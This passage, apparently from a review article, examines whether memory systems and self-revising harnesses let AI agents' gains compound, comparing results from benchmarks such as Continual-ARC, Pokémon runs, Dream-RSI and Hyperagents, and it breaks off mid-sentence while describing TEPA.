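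Some jobs also include drift. After the 20th database question, a migration adds a column of updated electronics prices but leaves the old column in place. An agent that trusts its notes can keep querying the old column and get plausible but wrong answers. In poker, the opponent changes its style of play four times, twice returning to a style it used earlier in the session.

### Full histories did better than most notes

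The simplest system keeps the whole history of the job in the context window. In the notepad system, the model keeps its own notes. Mem0 extracts individual memories and retrieves the ten most relevant. Claude Code and Codex keep one long conversation and compact it when necessary. The table shows the results for two models and the cost of one run through all six jobs.

| System | Model | Normalized gain | Cost |
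|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.6 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.5 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.3 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.4 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | $27.2 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.8 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.3 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history outperforms dedicated memory systems. Their results support this for the notepad and for ACE, the playbook system that did well in its builders' tests, but not for Mem0, which matched the full history on the same model at the same cost. The jobs are also short enough for a full history to be practical, which it might not be after a year of work.

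Sales forecasting accounts for much of the leading score. Calculated from the published totals, Sonnet 4.6 with a full history has a normalized gain of 71% on that job and between 3% and 25% on each of the others. Each sales problem includes only one store's figures for the past year, because the fictional company deletes older ones. An agent with memory can accumulate several years of figures from all three stores, while the reset control has to forecast from one store's past year. Much of what the agent carries forward is therefore sales data rather than lessons about forecasting. *Routed Continual Learning* (2026), which reuses the six jobs, wipes the folder where the agent works on sales forecasts so that information can't leak from one problem to the next.

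Memory sometimes made agents worse. Over 120 hands of poker, Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the standard unit of betting) without memory, 340 with its full history, and only 115 with a notepad. The notepad may have failed because the opponents changed, and a note that one opponent never folds is bad advice against another who folds often. Yet the same notepad produced the largest gain of any system on sales forecasting, so its average of 18.2% combines a large benefit with serious harm.

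Agents also overreacted to recent feedback. In one sales run, an agent decided that its sales forecast for a king-size bed frame in New York had been too high, and predicted flat sales of about 230 a year. After the next score, it decided that its forecast had been too low, and predicted growth of about 16% a year, up to 580. By then it had several years of evidence about New York, but it gave more weight to a single score.

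### Newer Claude models on the database job

By November 2026, newer models were doing much better on the database job. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes how Claude decides what to remember. According to a Chinese news report on the article, IT之家's *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明*, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.838 with memory and 0.655 without it, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 0.833 with memory and 0.644 without it.

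If Anthropic used the benchmark's own scoring, the normalized gain is about 53% for both models, compared with 43.6% for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. The absolute gain was smaller for Opus 5.5, at 0.183 compared with 0.346 for Sonnet 4.6. The score is the unused share of a 15-query budget, and a wrong answer counts as using the whole budget. Memory therefore saved Opus 5.5 the equivalent of about 2.7 queries per question, and Sonnet 4.6 about 5.2. Opus 5.5 made better use of its experience but had less to gain from it, because it needed fewer queries even without memory. The comparison is rough, since the harnesses may also have differed.

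The content of the notes also changed. *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026) reports that Sonnet 4.6 wrote down only untested guesses about why its answers were wrong. Opus 5 was the first model to work out why it had failed, check the explanation and record a rule. Its files contained tested rules, earlier answers and warnings about traps in the database.

Explicit instructions about what to store don't always help. When Anthropic required the model to record only its failures, memory was less useful than when the model chose what to record. Ouyang and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since ReasoningBank did best with lessons from both successes and failures. An agent told to omit successes can't store methods that have worked.

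### Puzzles that return in new versions

Instructions had a much larger and more positive effect in Continual-ARC. Its puzzles come from ARC, a set of visual reasoning problems in which a hidden rule turns one coloured grid into another. The agent sees the first grid and has to produce the second. It can submit an answer and learn only whether it is right, or request a demonstration, which is another pair of grids that follows the same rule. Each wrong answer and each demonstration adds 1 to the agent's penalty, with a limit of eight of each. Failing to solve the puzzle brings the full penalty of 16, so an agent can't lower its penalty by giving up instead of asking for help.

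The stream has 25 types of puzzle, each with its own rule and its own label, and each appears eight times. Every appearance uses a new grid, so a stored answer is useless but a stored rule is not. Several types are active at once, and a type may return in the next puzzle or after a gap of up to 141. After 200 puzzles, Lenton and colleagues freeze the agent's memory and give it two tests. The seen test has 100 new puzzles of the 25 familiar types, and so measures memorization. The unseen test has 100 puzzles of types the agent has never met, and so measures generalization. On each test, the "share saved" is the fraction of the reset control's spending that the agent avoids:

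S = (U₀ − U) / U₀

If the reset control uses 20% of its budget on a test and the agent uses 12%, the agent has saved 40%.

Lenton and colleagues included two simple systems for comparison. The demonstration cache saves every demonstration the model buys, without storing a rule, and shows it again for free when the same type returns. The program library prompts the model to write a Python program that carries out the rule, keeps the program if it reproduces the demonstrations, and runs it first when that type returns.

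They compared these systems with prime-agent, a publicly available harness that can save notes, functions and skills. In one condition they left it as shipped, although its standard instructions for the test already explained that puzzles would return and that feedback cost money. In another, they asked it after every puzzle to liberally save anything that might help later. In a third, they gave it expert guidance to write a program for each type of puzzle, check it against the demonstrations, save it and reuse it. The table shows the share saved with two models, the small Qwen3.5-9B and the stronger GLM-5.3 Flash.

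| System | GLM, seen | GLM, unseen | Qwen, seen | Qwen, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness as shipped | 12% | 0% | −1% | −1% |
| Harness asked to save liberally | 26% | about 0% | 2% | about 0% |
| Harness told to keep one program per type | 74% | 7% | 3% | about 0% |
| Demonstration cache | 44% | −2% | 37% | −1% |
| Program library | 81% | 5% | 65% | 3% |

None of the savings on unseen puzzles in the table is distinguishable from chance, and neither is the 12% for GLM as shipped. Over three separate runs, however, GLM saved 25% on seen puzzles, which is a clear effect. The demonstration cache, a simple program that replayed old examples, saved about twice as much, even though GLM was free to write whatever notes it liked.

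The harness could do better, because GLM saved 74% once it was told what to store. The pattern was similar with a third model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, in prime-agent and two other harnesses, hermes-agent and openclaw. As shipped, none of the three harnesses saved a measurable amount. The request to store liberally helped only prime-agent, which saved 42%, whereas all three saved 62% to 72% with the expert guidance. Qwen was too weak to benefit from the guidance on its own, but it saved 34% on seen puzzles when GLM wrote the programs and both models had the guidance.

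Some details of the setup could have disadvantaged the harnesses. Several of prime-agent's add-ons, including one for reviewing its notes, failed to load in these runs. Lenton and colleagues later repeated some of the streams with the add-ons working and found no difference beyond chance. They had also left openclaw's memory search unconfigured, but enabling it made no measurable difference in a shorter test. Lenton's employer builds agent systems, but none of these three.

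### Why general advice saved nothing

The harnesses failed at different points in the loop. With GPT-6 Luna, prime-agent carried nothing from one session to the next because it keeps only the notes that the agent marks as global, and the agent marked none in 600 sessions. Openclaw reviewed its records every hour but never added anything to the file that each new session reads, because its rules allowed it to add only items the agent had repeatedly searched for.

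With GLM, storage worked but retrieval usually failed. GLM wrote a rule in words for each of the 25 puzzle types, but prime-agent displayed at most six notes at the start of a session and selected them before the next puzzle was known. A type for which GLM already had a note returned 154 times, and the harness displayed the note only 40 of those times, which corresponds to a p of about 0.26 in the formula for the billing example. When the note was displayed, GLM solved every puzzle and used 10.6% of its budget. On the other 114 occasions it used 23.7%, nearly as much as the 24.7% that the reset control used on returning puzzles.

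Hermes-agent with GPT-6 Luna had the opposite problem. It loaded a stored skill on almost every return, but the skills contained general advice on how to approach puzzles. Advice to study the demonstrations carefully doesn't supply the particular rule an agent needs, so the agent still has to spend its budget on a demonstration. Even a note with the correct rule can save nothing if it ends with an instruction to check the rule against a fresh example.

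The advice also changed how the agent worked. Without memory, it ran code 8 to 15 times per puzzle, depending on how much reasoning effort the researchers allowed. With its skills loaded, it ran code only about two or three times per puzzle. At the lowest effort setting, it also bought more demonstrations on returning puzzles than the reset control did. Lenton and colleagues suspect that advice about method helps only models capable of acting on it, but they haven't tested this.

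General notes can help in other kinds of work. *SCLATE* (2026) tested ten combinations of harness and memory system with ten models, and every combination with memory outperformed the same harness without it. Agents score well on those tests by recalling working procedures from earlier sessions, so a note about procedure can contain what a later task requires. Adding a separate memory system helped less reliably. In 11 of 50 comparisons, it did worse than the harness's built-in notes and skills.

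### Remembering programs without learning to solve new puzzles

An agent could have done better on the unseen test by extracting general functions from its own programs and reusing them in later ones. All the rules in the stream come from one library of 160 basic functions, such as filling cells and shifting objects, and researchers have used the same library to solve some of the unseen puzzles.

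Lenton and colleagues told GLM to keep small, reusable functions in a shared file and write each solution as a short combination of them. By the end of the stream, the file held 75 functions and all 25 stored programs used it, but 21 of the programs consisted of a single call to a function containing the complete solution. Only one function served more than one program. GLM had followed the format of the instruction but still memorized one solution per puzzle type, and it saved nothing on unseen puzzles.

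GLM then received the relevant library directly, as 131 ready-made functions. It used them in fewer than one puzzle in ten, and again there was no measurable saving in demonstrations. The agent needs at least one demonstration to discover an unfamiliar rule, but the reset control used an average of 2.60 per unseen puzzle, so a saving of up to about 60% was possible.

Poor retrieval doesn't explain these results either. In another experiment, Lenton and colleagues put all 71 files that GLM had saved, about 89,000 tokens, directly into Qwen's instructions. Qwen's saving on seen puzzles rose from 34% to 64%, but its saving on unseen puzzles was still only 2%, which is indistinguishable from zero. Training Qwen's weights, by contrast, produced a substantial saving on unseen puzzles.

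There was one small exception: over many more repetitions of the unseen test, GLM's harness as shipped saved 8%, with a plausible range of 3% to 12%. The version told to keep programs saved only about 1% over three runs. GLM's looser notes in words may therefore generalize slightly better than exact programs, although they are much worse for memorization. The difference is small and could have other explanations, but such a trade-off would be expected because a program that solves one puzzle perfectly contains little that applies to another.

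### How the relations between tasks affect the result

How useful memory looks in a benchmark can depend on how much the tasks give an agent to reuse. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) controls this directly in coding, online research and language reasoning by comparing two kinds of task stream. In "compositional" streams, early tasks produce partial solutions, evidence or procedures that later tasks need. "Naive" streams don't guarantee any such connection.

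Different memory designs were hard to tell apart on the naive streams, but the compositional streams showed more clearly which ones could absorb and apply new experience, an ability researchers call plasticity. On naive streams and separate test tasks, the gains from memory were often small, and memory sometimes made agents worse. A lack of gain on an ordinary benchmark may therefore be due to unrelated tasks or to a bad memory. Success on a compositional stream shows what memory can achieve when someone has arranged the tasks to suit it. Most real jobs probably fall between the two kinds of stream.

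Shu and colleagues conclude that memory systems need to balance plasticity with stable reuse, meaning that an agent should learn new things without losing or misapplying old ones. Asawa and colleagues tried to measure the two separately. When a job changes, the agent has only older experience to use on the next problem, so they attributed the gain on that problem to stability. They attributed the remaining gain to plasticity. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was the most stable system but adapted less well to new information. Claude Code and the agents with full histories adapted fastest. ACE carried almost nothing useful across the changes, and the same was true of GPT-5.4 with a full history. Each job changes only a few times, so these estimates rest on few problems.

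Restricting which tasks can use a stored skill can protect an agent's performance on other tasks. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) tested this in 12 rounds of code repair with recurring families of tasks. The researchers kept the proposed skills and the decisions to accept them the same, and varied only which tasks could retrieve each skill. This alone determined whether a skill useful in its own family improved or harmed overall performance. They solved the problem by letting each family retrieve only its own skills. This prevents interference, but it also stops skills from helping with unfamiliar kinds of tasks, as they would need to for gains to compound.

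### Whether any gain curve steepens

The learning curves in Continual Learning Bench show no sign of compounding. For Sonnet 4.6 with a full history, reward on sales forecasting rises by the third of the 12 forecasts and then stays level. On spectrum monitoring, reward rises steadily as the agent maps the channels. On the database job, memory helps largely by preventing the drops to zero reward that are common when memory is wiped. On the other three jobs, the curves with and without memory nearly coincide. But the jobs last only 12 to 120 problems, so slow compounding would be hard to see.

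A benchmark's schedule can also make a curve steepen when learning isn't accelerating. In Continual-ARC, an agent has met 14 puzzle types after 50 puzzles and all 25 after 100, so 72% of the first 50 puzzles repeat an earlier type, as do 78% of the next 50 and all of the last 100. If the reset control needed the same effort for every puzzle, an agent with perfect memory and no ability to generalize would save 72% of that effort, then 78%, then 100%. Its curve would bend upward and then flatten at the maximum only because new types stopped arriving. Spectrum monitoring has a similar risk because more channels become visible after the 30th and 60th scans.

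The unseen test is a better check for compounding because it measures how much feedback an agent needs to discover a new rule. If experience made further learning faster, that amount would fall. For agents that stored programs, it didn't fall measurably, however much less feedback they needed on familiar puzzles. In the stock model, this corresponds to a φ near zero. GLM needed 8% less feedback with ordinary notes, which suggests a slightly positive φ, but this is a single measurement at the end of 200 puzzles and can't show whether the reduction would keep growing.

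Other benchmarks of late 2026 use longer chains of related work. *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) has agents practise two basic tasks before attempting a harder one related to both, and compares them with agents that had no practice. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) links assignments from 89 professional roles into 120 sequences of five levels each. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) gives agents a series of machine-learning research projects, and separately measures how earlier experience affects where they start, what they explore and their final results. An agent that learned to explore better could make discoveries faster, whereas one that only started from a better solution might gain a fixed advantage.

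Researchers could estimate φ in Continual-ARC by freezing an agent after 50, 100 and 200 puzzles and giving it the unseen test each time. If the effort needed to learn a new rule fell once and then stayed level, the agent would only have learned how to take the test.

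## Long runs and systems that revise their own methods

Two hundred puzzles may be too few for slow compounding to show. Other systems have run for much longer, through thousands of steps of one video game or repeated rounds of an expensive search, and some also rewrite the methods by which they learn. If gains compound anywhere, they should do so in these systems. But long runs cost a lot, so the systems' builders often report only one.

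### Ten thousand steps of Pokémon

Anthropic gave two Claude models a folder for notes as they played Pokémon Red, a video game in which players win badges by beating gym leaders, and compared their progress after about 10,000 steps. According to Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026), the older model, Sonnet 3.7, had made 413 files and won one badge, while Fable 5 had made ten files and won four. РБК-Україна's *Claude навчився "спати", як людина* (2026) reports that Sonnet 3.7's notes were 978,000 characters long, more than 22 times the length of Fable 5's 43,400.

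Sonnet 3.7 often opened a new file for a single battle, item or character. As the game changed, these notes went out of date, and the model spent more and more time tidying them. At one point it spent 17 steps only creating and deleting files. Fable 5 wrote down strategies it had tried and rules it had worked out, which it would otherwise have lost. It didn't record its money or position, because it could read both off the screen.

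The two runs differed in both the model and the notes, so we can't tell whether short, selective notes were the reason for the extra badges. Anthropic also described one game per model, as Thomas points out in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon*, so we don't know how much a second run would have differed. A single run can still show that something is possible, in this case that ten short files are enough for four badges, and its log can show where the time went.

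The model alone probably explains a good deal. A post on monkfrom.earth reports that earlier Claude models struggled through FireRed, a remake of Red, even with extra software, whereas Fable 5 finished it from screenshots with a minimal harness. The blogger qingze, in *The Brave Wanderer*, attributes half of Fable 5's fluency in FireRed to memorised walkthroughs, because the model wrote down the name of an item, "Oak's Parcel", 141 turns before the game showed it. That kind of knowledge is in the model's weights, so it would help even if the folder were empty.

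A comparison of two Gemini models supports the same conclusion. *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro reached the early milestones of Pokémon Crystal in about half the turns that Gemini 2.5 Pro needed with the same harness. The number of files an agent keeps is also a poor guide to its progress. In an earlier Anthropic comparison that qingze describes, Sonnet 3.5 kept 31 files and was still stuck in the second town after 14,000 steps.

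To separate the two effects, Anthropic would have to run each model several times with its notes and several times with the folder wiped at intervals, then give each model the other's notes. Lenton and colleagues did something similar to that last step when they gave Qwen the programs GLM had written. The Pokémon study's only evidence from within one model comes from a single incident. Correcting one false note about a location let Claude reach a city that the uncorrected run never reached.

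### What 128 review sessions added to a wiki

Another experiment in the same study comes closer to a learning curve. Anthropic had bought a software company, Stainless, whose roughly 350,000 internal documents totaled about 420 million tokens. Agents running Claude Opus 5 built a wiki from these documents over 128 successive sessions, writing, correcting and extending its pages. Anthropic tested the model on 25 questions, which it had to answer using the wiki alone. IT之家 reports that the share of marking criteria it met rose from 13% after 2 sessions to 48% after 128.

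Going from 2 sessions to 128 takes six doublings, so the score rose by 35/6, or about 5.8 percentage points per doubling. If every doubling added the same amount, the score after n sessions would be

score(n) = 13 + 5.8 × log₂(n/2)

On this curve, each doubling of the number of sessions adds a steady gain, so the gain per session shrinks quickly. The third and fourth sessions add 2.9 points each, while each of the last 64 adds only 0.09. To meet every criterion, the agents would need about nine more doublings, or roughly 60,000 sessions.

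However, two scores can't establish the shape of the curve between them. A straight line with a gain of 0.28 points per session also fits. But if the model would have scored close to zero with an empty wiki, the first two sessions added about 6.5 points each, over 20 times the later average. The scores therefore suggest diminishing returns, unless the model could already answer some of the questions without the wiki. Diminishing returns would be unsurprising, since the collection of documents was fixed and sensible agents would write the most useful pages first.

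The wiki was most useful alongside a search tool. With both, the model met 61% of the criteria, compared with 53% for search alone according to Qubit and 54% according to IT之家. In a second test, on documents about a company merger, the knowledge base scored 87% and ordinary search 73%, according to РБК-Україна. The wiki also saved about 20,000 tokens per question. If the agents read all 420 million tokens only once to build it, that saving would offset the reading after 21,000 questions. With fewer questions, the wiki would still improve the answers but would use more tokens than it saved.

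### Seven runs of one amusement park

Cognizant's *Self-Improving Agent Networks Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports much larger gains. Cognizant, an IT services company, tested its agents on Mini Amusement Parks, a business simulation in which the player makes one decision a day for 100 days. The player might build a ride, hire a janitor or pay for research that unlocks better rides. The agents earned a reward of 12,121 in the first run and 483,019 in the seventh, almost 40 times as much, with the same frozen models and no human help between runs.

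Six specialist agents cover rides, shops, staff, layout, research and guest surveys. Each reads its own strategy playbook and proposes two actions, and a coordinator chooses one. The agents can't edit the playbooks during a run. Afterwards, the harness evaluates the whole run and rewrites them, keeping strategies that succeeded and discarding those that failed. This is a clear case of an outer loop, and the simulator gives it an exact score for every run.

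A fortyfold rise over six intervals is an average of 85% per run. Such growth doesn't necessarily mean that learning compounds, because players in this game reinvest what they earn, so their money compounds. If, to use invented numbers, a park's money grows by 2% a day, it multiplies about 7 times in 100 days. At 5.8% a day it multiplies about 280 times, or 40 times as much. If what the agents learned in each run added the same 0.6 percentage points to daily growth, their final reward would rise by about 85% every time. Steady accumulation of knowledge could therefore produce the whole result. Plotting the daily growth rate, or the logarithm of the reward, for all seven runs would show whether learning sped up.

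Much of what the agents learned probably applies only to this game. The playbooks could record which rides repay their research costs and when to buy them, and the agents would face the same problem in the next run. The agents also had plenty of room to improve, since Cognizant says that human players outscored the strongest published agents about tenfold at this difficulty. Seven more runs with blank playbooks would show how much rewards vary by luck. A run in a different business simulation, with the playbooks from this one, would show whether the agents had learned anything about business in general. Without such a test, the result is strong evidence of memorization but doesn't show whether what the agents learned generalizes.

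### A harness that rewrites itself during play

Cognizant's method of revising the playbooks stayed the same throughout. Continual Harness lets an agent change more of the software around it, known as the harness. It grew out of Gemini Plays Pokémon, a project in which people watched Gemini models play and rewrote the harness when the models got stuck. With that help, and later with tools they wrote themselves, the models finished three Pokémon games between May and November 2025.

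Continual Harness replaces the people with the Refiner, which is another call to the same model that plays the game. The agent starts with screenshots, a text map of its surroundings and the game's buttons. At regular intervals, the Refiner reads the latest part of the trajectory and looks for signs of failure, such as walking in circles or calling a tool incorrectly. It then edits the agent's instructions, memory, skills and sub-agents, which are helpers that each handle one kind of job. The game never restarts, so the agent benefits from a repair at its next step.

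With the strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the median run of Pokémon Emerald reached all 31 milestones for $130. The same model in a minimal harness reached 98% of them for $215. With the weakest model, Flash-Lite, the minimal harness reached 20% of the milestones, and every self-refining version reached 13% or less. Weak models also gained little in the ACE and Continual-ARC experiments.

Karten and colleagues write that the quality of refinement compounds with the length of a run, but their clearest curve levels off. It shows how much longer the agent's navigation routes were than the shortest possible routes. The difference was nearly 50% at the start, fell below 10% early in the run, and stayed there for the rest of the 24 hours. A navigation skill can't improve once it finds the shortest route, so for progress to accelerate, the agent would have to keep finding new kinds of skill to develop.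 It was less successful at that. Gyms with a lot of dialogue and long battles remained weak spots, and the agent never used most of the skills it wrote.

Making tools can also waste time. In one of the earlier Gemini runs, the agent wrote a tool for choosing a destination from a menu and then called it in the wrong format 842 times, believing that the tool worked. It was stuck for 1,003 turns. Agents in that project mostly built tools in the first 50 to 200 turns after meeting an obstacle. After 500 turns without progress, they stopped inventing tools and repeated themselves.

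In this work's best test of compounding, Karten and colleagues loaded the skills, sub-agents and memory from a successful run into a new game, and either froze them or let the Refiner keep refining them. If a good repository speeds up further learning, the new run should do better than one started from scratch. On Emerald, it barely did. Runs that started with an inherited harness cost $110 to $140 and reached 96% to 100% of the milestones, about the same as runs that started from scratch.

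The paper contradicts itself on Pokémon Red. The main text says that agents which inherited a harness and kept refining it were more efficient at every milestone than those starting from scratch, and treats this as a sign of compounding. An appendix says that they fell behind the agents that started from scratch, and then behind even the minimal harness, because they stopped using the sub-agents they had inherited and wrote new ones that had never gone through repair. Only 6.4% of their sub-agent calls went to inherited ones. Until the contradiction is resolved, the Red result can't be used as evidence for or against compounding.

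### Unknown games with shared rules

Pokémon is a poor test of discovery, because models have read about it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games made to test AI, in which the player isn't told the rules or how the game is scored. A later blog post by Karten, *Continual Harness*, which has the same short title as the paper, reports a score of 20.54% on the 25 public games, at a cost of $774. Hermes, a harness that can also write skills and memories, scored 8.25% with the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and cost $5,674.

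Skills seem to account for much of the difference. In Continual Harness, 62% of the actions came from saved skills. Hermes wrote useful programs too, including some that searched for solutions, but it wrote them again each time it needed them. Only 0.07% of its tool calls saved a skill or a memory.

In the strongest games, Continual Harness spent the first few levels exploring and then cleared later levels with almost full marks, so later successes took less exploration than earlier ones. But the levels of one game share the same rules, and the agent started each new game without prior information. We would expect the same improvement within a game if an agent learns the rules once and then applies them. Compounding would mean that the agent needed fewer actions to work out the rules of the twenty-fifth game than those of the first, which would require it to carry its repository from game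 to game.

The reported comparison of action counts for Continual Harness and Hermes is misleading because the two systems had different limits. On the levels it completed, Continual Harness took 1.48 times as many actions as people did, while Hermes took 15.30 times as many. But Continual Harness stopped playing a game once it had used five times the human number of actions on a level, so its average could never exceed five times the human number. Hermes could continue for up to 10,000 actions, and it completed 70 levels to Continual Harness's 64.

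Other systems soon did far better. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists three that scored between 99% and 100% on the same public games in July 2026. The cheapest, which cost $400, writes a program that simulates the game, checks the program and then uses it to plan moves. The next cheapest accepts a theory of the rules only if it reproduces everything seen so far. These scores show that 20.54% was far below the limit of what an agent can learn while playing, but they don't show how much checking helped, because the systems use different methods and perhaps different models.

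### Replaying old searches to find better ones

Continual Harness improves an agent's tools but does not change the Refiner's procedure. Google's Dream-RSI improves an exploration strategy, a short program that directs an agent's search. In these searches, the agent proposes a piece of code or a mathematical construction, an evaluator scores it, and the agent then refines one of its attempts or starts a new line of work. The attempts form a tree, and the exploration strategy determines which branches to continue, how many to work on at once and when to stop.

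Finding a better strategy by trial and error takes a lot of computation, because each trial is an entire search. *Dream-RSI* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of that computation by using old searches as a simulator. A candidate strategy chooses a branch in a recorded tree, and the simulator returns the score that the original agent got there, without running the agent or the evaluator again. A language model revises the strategy several times, tests each version on every recorded search, and uses the best one for the next real search. The record of that search is then added to the collection.

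Suppose a recorded search made 100 attempts across five branches, and the winning branch already had the best score after two attempts. A strategy that tried each branch twice and then continued only the leader might find the same solution after 25 attempts, and replaying the record would show this with almost no new computation. But the record contains no results past the point where the original agent abandoned a branch. The new strategy is at least as good as the old one on past searches, but it may do worse on the next one.

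Dream-RSI used up to 162 times fewer agent calls than SimpleTES, an existing system, to write a fast program for the Lasso, a statistical method that picks out the most useful variables in a dataset. SimpleTES made 51,200 calls with the model gpt-oss-120b, and Dream-RSI made 317 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Zheng and colleagues also ran Gemini with a fixed strategy and otherwise identical settings. This run needed only 550 calls, 93 times fewer than SimpleTES, without any learning about how to search. Dream-RSI improved on the fixed strategy by a factor of 1.7.

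The resulting program averaged 2,931 milliseconds over six datasets, compared with 3,587 for the fixed strategy's program. The improvement came entirely from one large dataset, and the program was slower on the other five. With a second model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Dream-RSI again used 1.7 times fewer calls, and its program was faster on five of the six datasets.

Results on other tasks were mixed but mostly favourable. On four tasks that involved speeding up code for graphics chips, Dream-RSI matched the fixed strategy's results with 1.8 to 2.4 times fewer attempts on two, and produced code that ran 1.4 and 2.1 times as fast on the other two with a similar budget. On three mathematical problems, it did better on one, tied on one and did slightly worse on one. It also raised a harness's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, from 72.5% to 80.9%. That test had no fixed-strategy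 run for comparison because another full search would have cost more than $100,000. Meta-Harness, a system in which a coding agent edits harness code, scored 79%, which amounts to three or four fewer successes in 178 attempts.

On one task, ConvDiv, the strategy cut the number of attempts per round from 110 to 50 as results improved. Progress then stalled, the strategy raised the number again, and further gains followed. So improvements took fewer attempts for a while and then more, which doesn't look like steady acceleration.

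ConvDiv also provides a test of whether more experience helps. Strategies tested on all past searches reached a performance of 1.90, compared with 1.59 for strategies tested only on the latest one. But the first version used 786 calls and the second 430, so the extra searching may explain some of the difference. In another test on the same task, performance fell when Zheng and colleagues turned the history into written advice in the agent's instructions. They suspect that the advice narrowed the search. Raw records were again more useful than condensed lessons, although here the system tested strategies on them instead of reading them.

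Dream-RSI's name includes "recursive self-improvement", and its better strategies do produce new searches on which it can test still better ones. But the model that revises the strategy never changes, and neither does the way it works. *MLEvolve* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2026) leaves even more of the method fixed. The system, from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, designs machine-learning programs by searching through a branching set of attempts. When one branch stops improving, it can borrow ideas from others. After each valid attempt, the system stores the plan, the outcome and an analysis, and it retrieves relevant records before planning the next.

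On MLE-Bench, a collection of machine-learning competitions, MLEvolve won medals in 65.3% of cases in 12 hours, half the standard time. It gradually shifts from trying many branches to refining the best ones, but on a schedule its designers set in advance, so it doesn't learn how to search from experience. The experience it accumulates is about the current task. A medal rate measured at the end of each search can't show whether discoveries sped up along the way. To test for compounding, Du and colleagues could carry memory over from one competition to the next and measure how long the system takes to reach a given score.

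### Improving the improver

The *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) tries to improve its own improvement process. It starts with one coding agent, which edits its own code to produce a new version while its language model stays frozen. The system tests each version on programming tasks and adds it to an archive. It then picks a parent from the archive for the next edit, favouring versions that score well and have few descendants. Because the archive keeps old versions, the system can return to one that looked unpromising at first.

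Over 80 rounds, the agent's score on the tasks used for selection rose from 14% to 38%, and its score on the full benchmark rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The gains were expected to compound because editing an agent's code is itself a programming task, so an agent that programs better should also be better at improving itself. The starting and final scores alone can't show whether this happened. The agent also didn't revise every part of the process, since a fixed, hand-written procedure determined what each new version should try to improve.

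*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed that restriction. Its system combines an agent that does tasks with an improver that can rewrite both that agent's code and its own. On programming, this brought no advantage over the 2025 system, with scores rising from 14% to 34% on the selection tasks. It did help in other work. When the system had to predict which research papers a conference would accept, its best agents scored 71% on unseen papers, compared with a median of 0% when the improver couldn't change.

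In those runs, the improver invented an experience repository. It wrote code to track every version's score and began to store explanations and plans. One entry records that version 55 judged papers accurately but rejected too many, that version 64 was better balanced, and that the next step should combine the two. A later entry records that a change had gone too far in the other direction and explains how to correct it.

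Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested whether the improver had become better at improving in general. They took agents from the paper-review and robotics runs and gave them an unfamiliar job, marking solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the improver and let it make 50 new versions of the task-solving agent. The table shows the median gain in accuracy over five runs.

| Carried over from earlier work | Gain after 50 versions |
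|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 points |
| Task-solving agent only | 10 points |
| Improver only | 62 points |
| Both | 63 points |

This is the best evidence in this group of studies that experience can raise the rate of later improvement. The transferred task-solving agents scored zero at first, so they did not already contain solutions to the new tasks. The system improved because it had a better procedure for making changes, which worked in a field where it had no experience.

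Part of the gain is less impressive than it looks, because the original agent scored zero for not giving its answers in the required format, not because its model couldn't mark mathematics. An improver that fixed the format could raise the score a long way in one step. The results for the task-solving agent alone are consistent with this, since their confidence interval runs from 0 to 56 points, as it might if some runs fixed the format and others didn't. A starting agent that already used the right format would give a fairer measure of what the improver had learned.

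The advantage also shrank with time. In a longer experiment, the improver could keep rewriting itself for 200 rounds. Systems that started with the transferred agents reached 64%, and those that started from nothing reached 61%, a difference that could easily be chance. The transferred improver had already gained 63 points in 50 rounds, so it reached about the same level much sooner but hardly improved after that. Higher scores were possible. When Zhang, Zhao and colleagues started the system from an existing expert-designed marker, it raised the score from 67% to 70%.

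They conclude that the experiments don't yet establish self-accelerating improvement. In the terms of the stock model, the improver's experience raised the rate of progress once, which fits a φ above zero but gives little information about its size. Their transfer test contains a single handover, from two earlier jobs to a third. A more informative test would pass the improver through a series of unfamiliar jobs of similar difficulty, with working output formats from the start, and count the rounds it needs to reach a set level in each. If the count fell only at the first handover, the system would have learned some good habits, such as keeping score and taking notes, whereas a count still falling at the fifth and sixth would mean the gains were compounding.

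## Tests of outdated, wrong and overgrown memories

In the stock model, an outdated lesson disappears from the store, and the agent loses only the value of that lesson. In a real repository the lesson usually stays, and following it can leave the agent worse off than if it had no memory, as in the billing example. Researchers have produced this result in several ways, and in most cases they have also tried to fix it. What matters for compounding is whether the fix lets the agent keep improving or only stops it from getting worse.

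### When the right tool becomes the wrong one

*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested outdated memories on series of 160 small tasks. In each task the agent had to choose a tool, and a hidden rule determined which tool worked. The rule held steady for 40 tasks, shifted slightly for the next 40, reversed for another 40 and went back for the last 40. All the memory designs were tested on the same 50 series.

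An append-only memory keeps every entry available for retrieval. It worked well in the first two phases. During the reversal, the agent that used it succeeded 21.0% of the time, compared with 30.9% for an agent with no memory. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with real data files and software tools, the rates were 20.3% and 29.8%.

Giving priority to the newest entry made no difference. That memory recorded only successes, and an agent that keeps choosing the old tool has few new successes to record. This is an example of the self-reinforcing error that Du describes.

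The repair, TEPA, withdraws a note once events contradict it. TEPA labels each note with the matter it concerns and counts how often later outcomes support it (s) or conflict with it (f). The note's estimated reliability is

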